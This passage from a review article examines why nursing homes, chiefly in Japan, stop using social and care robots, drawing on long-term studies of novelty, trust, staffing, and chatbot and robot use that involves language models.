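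| 4 weeks | 7.4 | 5.6 | 2.5 times |
| 12 weeks | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 times |
| 26 weeks | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 times |

The table includes a three-day study because some researchers would count it as long-term. *The impact of encouraging utterances*, a 2026 study of older adults who met a conversational robot over six weeks, notes that the field has no agreed definition of long-term interaction. One proposed minimum is five sessions, and another is three sessions on consecutive days.

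Four weeks of data also can't show where use will settle. Suppose that use in a second home also starts at ten a day but falls toward zero, with a T of just under seven weeks. In the first four weeks, use in the two homes differs by at most about a quarter of a use per day, too little to notice in real records. After six months, residents in the first home still use their robot three times a day, while those in the second use theirs about once every four or five days.

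The curve doesn't show why use falls. Under the novelty explanation, people use the robot less because it has become familiar, even if it works as well as before, staff have as much time for it and everyone finds it just as reliable. Researchers would have to check whether these conditions hold.

### What the longer studies found

The most detailed evidence comes from the Netherlands. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2018), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, followed people living with a Karotz, a rabbit-shaped robot that read out news, weather forecasts and reminders. They interviewed one person per household up to six times. After a month, most said the novelty had begun to fade, and after two months it had gone completely.

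The number of people interviewed fell from 21 at the start to 13 after two months and 7 after six months. Nearly half of those remaining after the second month left, whereas few should have left that late if fading novelty were the only reason. But some may have been bored for weeks before they gave up, and others may have been tired of the interviews rather than the robot. The robot also spoke no Dutch, which probably discouraged some people.

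The interviews came from a larger project with 70 robots. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), de Graaf and colleagues concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to start using it, and useful for them to continue. That fits the novelty account well. But most of the people still being interviewed after six months said they valued the robot's company more than its practical functions, so "useful" has to include being pleasant to have around.

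*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), from the same project, reports that people's opinions of the robot fell at first and later rose again, which a simple decay curve does not predict. The paper attributes the rise to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. People who disliked the robot also left the study, and this alone can raise the average. If five people rate a robot 2 and five rate it 4, the average is 3. If the first five leave, the average becomes 4 without anyone changing their mind.

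People may also keep a robot after they stop using it for its original purpose. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) revisited 19 families in Canada who had borrowed a reading robot for a preschool child four years earlier. The children had outgrown its lessons, but 18 families still had it. Some played music on it, some had passed it on, and others kept it as a memento. A family may keep a robot for sentimental reasons, but a nursing home that keeps one in a cupboard has probably just not thrown it out.

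Benefits may fade even if use continues. In a South Korean study of Hyodol, a talking doll, older people had fewer depressive symptoms after three months, but the improvement had disappeared by six months. The Osaka researchers who gave five women a RoBoHoN for 18 months cite this result and see a similar pattern in their own data.

The women's loneliness scores don't clearly show a benefit that faded with novelty. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* reports that their average loneliness, on a scale from 20 to 80, was 43.2 before the robot came back, 36.0 after four months and 37.4 after 18 months. If the benefit had vanished with the novelty, the average should have risen back towards its starting level, but it rose by only 1.4 points between four and 18 months. All five women were less lonely at the end than at the start. This isn't good evidence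 that the robot had a lasting effect, though, because the women had apparently just spent two months without it when they gave their first scores, and missing it may have made them lonelier than usual. One of them also began to see more of her family.

To learn why use changes, researchers need to know both when people used the robot and what they thought of it. *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, 2022) combined usage logs with the accounts of older adults in the United States who had a robot at home for one to 12 months. No published study has done this for a year with a social robot in a Japanese nursing home.

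### People can lose interest without losing trust

The few studies that measure trust more than once suggest that it often holds steady or rises. If people used robots less because they trusted them less, trust and use should fall together.

Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026), working in the Netherlands, distinguished cognitive trust, a judgement of the robot's competence, from affective trust, which is closer to feeling at ease with it. People talked with a robot during a card-based task and rated their trust at three points. *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots* reports that cognitive trust stayed stable while affective trust gradually rose. Both were higher when the robot behaved more sociably. Since friendliness raised people's estimate of the robot's competence, a friendly talking robot in a nursing home could end up with more trust than its performance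 deserves.

Trust can grow while a robot keeps making mistakes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a Nao, a small humanoid, more with each session although its error rate never changed. They may have underestimated the robot at first and corrected themselves, or they may have gradually come to rely on it too much. In another study the paper describes, professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its movements. In a third, the first failure reduced trust more than later ones did. A robot that breaks down in its first week could therefore lose much of the staff's trust while it is still new.

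There is very little evidence from care staff. Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, searched for studies from 2015 to 2025 that measured medical staff's trust in a robot they had worked with, and found three. Only one took place in an ordinary workplace, a nursing care clinic in Estonia that had a robot for two weeks. The share of staff who found it trustworthy rose from 55% to 60%, but 20 people answered the first questionnaire and only five answered the second, so the 60% represents three people.

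Research on older adults has other gaps. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a 2025 review of 47 studies, found that most direct encounters with robots took place in laboratories. Nearly all the studies measured trust between one person and one robot. Only two examined a robot with several people, mainly by showing videos, even though nursing-home residents usually have to share a robot.

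Averages can also hide opposite trends in use, like those of the Israeli "Fans" and "Skeptics". Zafrani also surveyed 384 people about the same exercise robot and found that fear of robots affected their opinion of it more than trust did. If half the residents in a home avoid a robot from the first day and the other half use it steadily, average use will look moderate even though neither half has grown tired of the robot.

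### Other reasons why use falls

At least six explanations other than fading novelty could account for why people used a robot at first and later put it away, and each predicts something that fading novelty does not.

| Explanation | How use would change | What would tell it apart from novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Staff learn that the robot is weak | Falls as failures add up, then settles | Staff's estimates of its success move towards the recorded rate |
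| Workload | Falls when staff are busy and recovers when they have time | Use follows the staff rota |
| The robot's champion leaves | Drops soon after one person's departure | Homes where that person stayed see no such drop |
| Breakage and cost | Stops at a fault, a bill or the end of a contract | Use returns after a free repair |
| Residents decline or die | Falls as particular users are lost | Each remaining user uses it as much as before |
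| The home bought it for the subsidy | Low from the start | Homes that paid full price use it more even in the first month |

Of these explanations, staff accurately learning what the robot can do is the hardest to separate from novelty, because both produce a quick fall that slows down. It also matters most for trust, because staff who know how often a robot fails may be right to leave it idle, while bored staff may not be. To tell the two apart, a researcher could replace the robot with one that looks different but performs the same. If novelty is the explanation, interest should jump again even among staff who know the new robot is no better, whereas if learning is the explanation, it should jump only if the new look leads staff to expect more.

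In MHLW's survey, homes gave up lifting aids about as often as communication devices, and disappointment with the results was the most common reason for both. Residents may tire of a robot's songs, but hardly anyone uses a lifting aid for entertainment. Sakura's staff rejected their lifting machine almost at once, so there was no early enthusiasm to fade. Fading novelty therefore can't be the general reason Japanese homes stop using robots.

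Workload explains what happened to Paro at Sakura better than boredom does, since one resident wanted to use it more, but staff had no time to watch her. A pause for this reason may be temporary. Once a home fills its vacancies, it will probably start using the robot again, unless the people who knew how to use it have left.

Subsidies are a good explanation for why homes gave up some kinds of machine, but a poor one for others. Homes bought most of their powered suits with public money, but less than a third of their communication devices, so subsidies can't easily explain why they later gave up so many of those devices. However, some of the devices came through research projects, and a home can easily accept a robot it doesn't want if the robot costs it little.

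Deaths reduce use more slowly than boredom does, but they add up. In a British trial of robot pets, 20 of 83 residents died within four months. If residents continued to die at that rate, half of the original users would be gone after about ten months, even if none of them lost interest. The trial overlapped with the first wave of Covid-19, so the rate is probably higher than usual. A steady death rate also makes use decline exponentially, just as fading novelty would with a T of more than a year, so a good fit to the formula is not evidence of boredom.

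A smooth decline in robot use may come from sudden stops. If 20 homes each put their robot away on a different day, their combined use falls gradually. Researchers can tell whether use faded or stopped suddenly only by looking at each home's log separately and noting when staff left, machines broke and residents died.

The explanations also combine. When Ittokai's residents tired of Pepper, the staff were right to notice that its small set of exercises was a weakness, which novelty had hidden for a while. Fading novelty is a plausible part of the explanation for talking robots with little to say, and the five women in Osaka talked to their robot less after the first week. It fits Paro less well, because residents' moods at Toyoura still improved after a year of sessions, though some residents were new to the robot.

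### Pet robots and the staff who look after them

Some of the best evidence on what staff contribute comes from care homes outside Japan. Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2022), in *Social Robots in Aged Care*, interviewed 11 staff at six Australian organisations that owned their robots, most of whom had used them for more than a year. Some had robot pets, some had a Nao, and three had both.

One man who had used a Nao for over four years said residents were excited the first few times but got used to it within about a month. A colleague at the same organisation said people with dementia laughed at it for five or ten minutes but could spend hours with Paro or a robot cat. At another organisation, staff who had used a Nao for a year or more were enthusiastic and said residents looked forward to it.

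Who ran the robot may explain the difference between the two organisations. At the second one, a worker called Carol programmed songs in the languages of residents who spoke no English, and wrote a manual for her colleagues. Without training, she said, a robot is "just going to end up in the cupboard". The man whose residents had lost interest wished he were better at programming new things for it to do. Someone like Carol can keep a robot novel by changing what it does, so when she leaves, residents may seem to tire of the robot when they actually miss her work. Yuan and colleagues doubt that this arrangement can last because care staff change jobs so often.

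The researchers found many of the homes through news stories about their robots, and people with good experiences were probably more willing to be interviewed. The contrast between the Nao users is still informative, because it appeared even in this favourable group. But it comes from only seven people, and the residents may also have differed.

Robot pets need less programming, and some evidence suggests that they hold people's interest. *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* (Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) describes the British trial, which took place in eight homes in Cornwall. Four homes received a robot cat and a robot dog to use as they liked, and the other four received theirs four months later. In the first four months, residents' average score for psychiatric symptoms fell from 19.2 to 9.6 in the homes with robots and rose from 16.6 to 19.4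 in the others. The staff who did the scoring knew who had a robot. The comparison included only survivors, and more residents had died in the homes with robots (15 of 41, against 5 of 42).

Bradwell and colleagues conclude that there was no novelty effect. Their evidence for the full eight months is what staff said in interviews at the end. Staff stopped keeping diaries after four months because the pandemic left them no time, and the diaries from homes with robots covered only 109 of about 480 possible days. Staff are also more likely to fill in a diary on a day when somebody used the robot. The trial shows that staff had not given up on the robot pets after eight months, but it can't rule out that residents used them less.

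The pandemic also changed how staff used the robot pets. They tended to reserve each one for a particular resident instead of passing it round a group. That may strengthen the resident's attachment, but if she dies, the robot can go mostly unused until staff find somebody else who wants it.

People can also abandon a robot they believe works. Yuan and colleagues describe an earlier interview study in which staff agreed that Paro was good for residents but still stopped using it. Paro was often unavailable, and staff hadn't learned how to use it, worried about hygiene, and were afraid of breaking something so expensive. These reasons have little to do with novelty or with distrust of what Paro does for residents.

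For *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care*, Koh, Toomey and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 staff and managers from eight Irish nursing homes, three of which had robot pets. One home had thrown out its robot cat during the pandemic over concerns about cleaning it. Most interviewees said their home could never afford a Paro. Fifteen of the 22 had never used a robot pet and were judging from a five-minute video, so the study is better evidence of why homes don't buy robots than of why they stop using them.

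### Is Japan a special case?

If Japanese people are unusually fond of robots, their experience may not apply elsewhere. A robot might succeed in Japan because of that fondness, and one that fails there should do even worse in other countries.

Surveys conflict on whether Japanese people are especially fond of robots. Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn (2015), in *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, found that people in Britain felt more negative about humanoid robots than people in Japan. But Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries for *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* and found that the Americans were the most positive and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the respondents belonged to online communities for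 owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample was hardly typical of any country.

In *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009), MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots. But in tests of unconscious associations, both groups linked weapons more strongly with robots than with people, and both had more pleasant associations with people. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that factors other than attitudes, including government policy, better explain why Japan has adopted so many robots. None of these three surveys was about nursing-home residents, and all are more than ten years old.

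The way people treat robots over time looks much the same across countries. Zhao and McEwen describe two early studies of children, one in a Japanese primary school and the other in a Californian nursery. In both, the children's excitement faded within about two months and they came to treat the robot as a normal part of the room. Japanese owners held funerals for their robot dogs when Sony stopped supporting them, and some of the Canadian families gave their reading robot a kind of retirement ceremony. An Australian nurse said that taking a robot cat away from a resident with dementia would cause trouble, which staff at Sakura would have recognised from their experience with Paro. Staff in Dublin and Tokyo had similar problems with their air-purifying robot.

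Tastes in robot design may differ more between countries. Bradwell and colleagues report that older people in Britain seem to prefer robot cats and dogs to Paro. A Japanese home's experience with Paro may therefore be a poor guide to how much British residents would like it.

Japan's policies are more clearly unusual than its attitudes. A Japanese home may have bought a Paro with a subsidy or borrowed one from a researcher, while Irish managers who can't afford a Paro have none to stop using. Japanese homes can also earn bonuses by keeping their bed sensors in use. These arrangements affect the share of homes that stop using a robot, so the Japanese rates can't simply be applied to other countries. But a lifting machine that takes too long to fetch, or a talking robot that only one member of staff can program, is likely to cause the same problems anywhere.

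## Do these findings apply to robots that run on language models?

Most talking robots in Japanese nursing homes so far have worked from prepared material. A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, composes a new reply each time, so a robot that uses one shouldn't run out of things to say. This removes one reason homes put talking robots away, though somebody still has to fetch, charge and watch them. A language model could also lead people to rely on robots too much, because a fluent wrong answer is harder to notice than silence. No published study seems to have followed such a robot in a Japanese nursing home for a year, so the best evidence comes from short trials with older adults and longer studies of chatbots.

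### Demonstrations and trials in 2026

Japan's government wants 10 million AI robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). IT之家's *日本目标到2040年部署1000万台AI机器人，应对劳动力短缺* (2026) reports that the economy ministry, METI, published this target in June 2026 as part of a revised strategy. The target covers 18 fields, so care would get only a share of the robots. METI will also give 1 trillion yen over five years to Noetra, a venture founded by SoftBank, Sony, Honda and others, to develop the AI models that drive the robots.

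The new humanoids are still on trial in nursing homes. Charm Care, which runs more than 100 private homes, has been testing a two-legged robot called cinnamon since July 2026. In October it agreed to buy 300 million yen of shares in the maker, Donut Robotics. The announcement, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), describes the robot's patrol function as complete. The companies have yet to develop its next function, which is going to residents who press the call button and helping with their requests. They report that residents have responded positively, but by October those residents had known the robot for about three months at most. As a shareholder, Charm Care also has a reason to keep cinnamon even if staff find it slow, so continued use there would be weaker evidence of trust than in a home with no stake in the company.

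Other robots are further from daily use. At a Tokyo trade fair in October, the reporter 서 watched a humanoid called Ena fold a T-shirt and zip it into a bag (*'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은*, 2026). An employee of its maker, Enactic, was steering it by remote control, so the demonstration showed that Ena's arms can fold a shirt, but not that its software can do so alone in a resident's room. Enactic plans to start selling Ena in 2028 for cleaning, laundry and watching over residents at night, according to the Sankei Shimbun's *介護現場の人手不足を補う「ヒト型助手ロボット」* (2026). Such tasks make up about 30% of the work in care homes. Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya has tried a wheeled humanoid that carries dishes on a tray, according to *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026).

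AIREC, a humanoid at Waseda University in Tokyo, is meant for heavier work. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes how it lifted a mannequin from a hospital bed, turned, and set it down in a wheelchair without human help. Earlier Japanese robots had lifted real people, but a carer had to help, for example by lifting the legs. The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall but weighed only 15 kilograms. Holding a 50-kilogram person would require about 375 newton-metres of torque from each shoulder motor, and AIREC's are rated at 220.

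AIREC also replayed a movement recorded in simulation, without adjusting to what happened, and the same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed. The software coped with sudden pushes in simulation, but the physical test didn't use that ability. A resident who stiffens or grabs the bed rail would be a much harder test than a mannequin. Miller and colleagues consider safety a deeper problem than strength, because there is no guarantee that a typical neural network will keep the robot's movements safe when the situation changes slightly. The wider project still aims to have robots changing nappies by 2030, according to APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026).

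AIREC learned to lift by trial and error in simulation, not from a language model. Better conversation would not have made Hug quicker for staff at Sakura to fetch, and it won't solve AIREC's problems.

### Which reasons for giving up a robot would disappear?

Developers usually add a language model to an existing robot such as Pepper and leave its movements and controls largely unchanged, according to the review *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026). An upgraded Pepper could chat about a resident's home town, but it would have the same motors and batteries and would still be hard to see from the back row.

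| Why homes left talking robots idle | What a language model changes |
|---|---|
| The same phrases and quizzes every week | It can produce new ones on request |
| Poor conversation | Replies improve, if the robot hears correctly |
| Only one worker can program the robot | Others can give it instructions in ordinary words |
| Staff have to fetch, charge and store it | Nothing |
| A carer has to stand beside it | Little, and the carer may have more to check |
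| Faults, old batteries, end of support | Nothing, and the supplier must also keep the model running |
| Price | It usually adds a running cost |

The third row could matter most in practice. In the Australian homes, residents seemed to lose interest where nobody was good at programming the robot. If any carer can ask the robot for a quiz about 1950s films, its use no longer depends on one enthusiast who may leave. Somebody should still check the quiz, because a language model can easily invent a film.

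Robots that run on language models will probably still need staff time. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), another review, concludes that companion robots work best as a programme with set sessions and trained staff, not as a device left in a common room. Its evidence comes mostly from Paro, which doesn't talk, but a robot that talks with one person at a time seems even harder to share.

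### Trials with older adults have been short

The best sign of improvement comes from a geriatric day-care unit where Blavette and colleagues refined a robot in several rounds and added a language model, Vicuna-13B. According to a summary by Qiu and colleagues, the robot's acceptability score rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30 and its usability score from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100. The robot also understood people more often. Some of the gain may have come from the other refinements, and neither score shows whether people would still use the robot a year later.

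Older adults in Sweden had more trouble with a robot that used GPT-3.5. It interrupted them, replied slowly, repeated itself and gave outdated information. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would make fewer of these mistakes. But interruptions and delays also depend on how well the robot recognises speech and judges when someone has finished talking, which is difficult when people speak quietly or pause to find a word.

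A better model also can't help a person who doesn't know how to start the conversation. Lima and colleagues compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot in dementia care. People talked readily with all three, but the robot took more mental effort to use because they had to say its name to get its attention.

The longer deployments that Qiu and colleagues describe were four weeks of well-being coaching and five weeks of mental exercises in a retirement home. People kept taking part in both, but a novelty effect could easily last that long. Some developers haven't yet tested their robots on older people. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) reports a user study in which ten participants, all aged 20 to 30, rated the version with a language model highest on every measure, including safety and trust.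 Unlike young adults, many nursing-home residents can't rephrase a request or walk away when a robot misunderstands them.

### Mistakes that sound like answers

Older talking robots often made their failures obvious. Palro gave no response if a resident spoke too early, and everyone in the room could see when Pepper stopped in the middle of a song. A robot that runs on a language model can mishear a resident and give a sensible reply to something the resident never said. The resident may not notice the mistake, and a carer across the room hears what sounds like a pleasant conversation.

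*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of robots with language models, concludes that these models often make over-trust and over-reliance worse. People trust a robot more readily when it seems human, adapts to them and follows social norms, though none of these qualities makes its answers more likely to be true. They also can't see how it arrives at those answers. The review warns that short trials miss how trust changes once a robot is part of daily life, so its conclusion is better supported for first impressions than for long-term use.

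Better models make serious mistakes rarer, but also harder to learn from. Suppose a robot reports 20 residents' requests a day to a carer, who checks two of them. If 20% of the reports are wrong, she will find a mistake every two or three days and soon learn to be careful. If only 0.5% are wrong, she will find one about every hundred days and miss nine others. The second robot is far safer, with one mistake every ten days instead of four a day. But the carer has little reason to keep checking, and if she stops, she won't find out when the robot gets worse, for example after a software update.

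Staff could come to rely on a robot's reports about residents without ever talking to the robot. Qiu and colleagues describe a voice assistant that asks older adults about their symptoms and writes summaries for clinicians, and a Japanese system that estimates a person's score on a dementia test from everyday conversation. If a summary leaves out a resident's chest pain, nothing prompts the nurse to check, just as nothing prompts a night worker to check when a bed sensor stays silent. Few of the studies they review systematically report how the system fails or what carers should do when it is uncertain.

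The risk of over-reliance is greatest with software that nobody has to fetch, such as a voice assistant by the bed, because a nursing home has little reason to put it away.

### What chatbot users do after weeks or months

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of whether a chatbot's varied conversation keeps people interested over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports their four-week experiment, which randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one language model. The versions' manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers set the warmth by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals or subtracting it, which let them vary the warmth in small, even steps. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

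After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell by about 3 points for the warm versions and rose by about 4 for the cold ones. People rated the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful throughout the month. The warm versions' decline was much gentler than the one Ittokai reported with Pepper, but participants were following a study schedule, so the results can't show whether they would have come back unprompted.

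Attachment, however, grew. People's sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once, although Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random. Yet a month with a warm version did not improve people's emotional or social health compared with a month with a cold one.

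Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern they describe as a sign of dependency. About a quarter would fit this pattern even if chance alone decided whether each person's wanting and liking rose or fell. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

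The experiment measured reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the model between conversations, acting on its advice and using its information. In the first week, reliance was 7 points higher among people assigned to talk about personal matters than among those assigned to politics. By the fourth week, the gap was 10 points. Whether this was over-reliance depends on how good the advice was, which the reliance score doesn't measure.

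Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. This suggests that memory alone wouldn't keep people interested, although one former Pepper owner was disappointed that his robot forgot him.

Other studies have had more mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises an experiment in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks and did not come to see it as a friend. It also describes a four-week study of ChatGPT in which people who talked to it for longer were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, though lonely people may have talked to it more to begin with. The study's own report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found that participants across all groups were slightly less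 lonely after four weeks but also had slightly less contact with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

The longest follow-up is in *Living with AI Companions* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 (25%) had stopped using it. The share among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 9% to 72%, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply had also stopped. Even at 25%, many people had given up a chatbot that can talk about anything and that, unlike a robot, nobody has to fetch or charge.

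Among the 331 people who kept using the chatbot, the share who described it at least partly as a companion rose from 52% to 66%. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to continue. Sustained heavy use went with slightly lower well-being, mainly because heavy users spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues measured that time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot reduced it or whether people who already had less company turned to the chatbot more.

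In nursing homes, too, many residents might lose interest in a talking robot while a few come to depend on it, as one resident at Sakura depended on Paro. But Character.AI users chose the service and can open it whenever they like, so heavy dependence should be less common among residents than among those users, as long as residents share a robot rather than each having their own.

### Can a robot correct people's trust in it?

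*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) proposed a way to correct people's trust in a machine while they are using it. The method addresses the problem Lee and See described, in which people get no new evidence until they change their behaviour. It monitors a person's behaviour and gives a cue only when the person seems to be relying on the machine too much or too little.

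It uses four quantities: the machine's chance of success (P_auto), the user's belief about that chance (P_trust), the user's own chance of success (P_man), and the user's belief about her own chance (P_self).

**Over-trust: P_trust > P_self, although P_man > P_auto**

**Under-trust: P_trust < P_self, although P_man < P_auto**

Over-trust here means believing that the machine is better at the task than you are when it is actually worse. A carer who thinks a robot is right 95% of the time when the real figure is 85% overestimates it, but this doesn't count as over-trust if she would be right only 80% of the time herself. Researchers using this method don't have to ask her what she believes. If she hands the task to the machine, they infer that she trusts it more than herself, and then they only need to estimate whether she or the machine is really better.

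Okamura and Yamada tested the over-trust half online with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's inspection or check the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a storm began and its success rate fell to 50%, while people who checked the pictures themselves were still right well over 80% of the time. A meter on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout. The program gave a cue when a participant wrongly relied on the drone and had also done so at one or more of the two previous checkpoints.

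| Cue | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |

Without a cue, people barely changed their behaviour, even though they could hear the thunder and see the meter drop. The written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea," worked best, and only the group that saw it inspected by hand significantly more often than the group without cues. Every group was worse at telling potholes from clear road in the storm than in good weather, but the group with the written warning was significantly better at it than the group without cues. In the storm, the warned group was right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for the group without cues, though the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.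 Even with the written warning, people left more than a third of the checkpoints to a drone that did no better than chance.

The analysis covers only 116 of the 194 participants. The other 78 steered the drone off its route and ran out of time. People who struggle with the controls may respond differently to a warning, and a care home would have to plan for them.

Researchers disagree about how useful a constant display is. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, a review, says that showing a system's uncertainty can improve calibration, but the meter in the drone experiment did not. One likely reason is that constant monitoring can add to people's workload, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out. A carer on a busy shift is even less likely to watch a meter than someone flying a simulated drone.

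The later paper *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) objects that the original rule for when to give a cue only counts wrong choices. The rule ignores, for example, which tasks the person has seen the machine fail at, although this affects what she expects next. The paper's method, Pred-RC, learns from this shared history to predict whether the person will rely on the machine, and uses the prediction to decide whether to give a cue.

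Cues can also lower trust too much. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants got help recognising when an AI stated too much or too little confidence. They noticed the problem, but they also lost trust in the AI's predictions and used it less than they should have. Repeated warnings from a robot about its own reliability could be enough to make staff stop using it.

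### Would it work in a nursing home?

The method could suit care staff in a narrow task. Suppose a robot asks residents who press the call button what they need and sends the answer to a carer's handset. It gets the request right 95% of the time in a quiet room but 70% with the television on, and a carer who asks in person gets it right 90% of the time. If she accepts several reports in a row from a noisy room, the handset could prompt her to ask the resident herself. The home would first have to measure these rates, which is harder with a language model than with a simulated drone because the model's mistakes depend on what people say as well as on the noise.

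Time pressure is a further difficulty, since a carer may accept a report only because she is busy with someone else. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the person's own success rate by a factor below 1 when she has other work to do. With a factor of 0.7, the carer's 90% would count as 63%, which is below the robot's 70%, so the warning would never appear. This describes her decision more realistically, but the resident is just as likely to get the wrong help. A home that adjusted its warnings this way would get the fewest when it was most short of staff.

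The part of the method that addresses under-trust might help when staff have stopped using a machine after a few bad experiences. It could prompt them to try the machine again under conditions where it usually works. The drone experiment did not test this.

People with dementia are much less likely to benefit from these cues. The best cue was a written sentence, which a resident would have to read, understand and connect with another course of action. A resident who tells a robot about a pain may not be choosing between the robot and a nurse, and she may have forgotten the warning by the next conversation. It would be safer for the robot to pass any mention of pain, a fall or fear directly to staff, so that her safety doesn't depend on how well she judges the robot. Okamura and Yamada recruited their participants online, aged 20 to 69, and no published trial seems to have tested the method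 with care staff or nursing-home residents.
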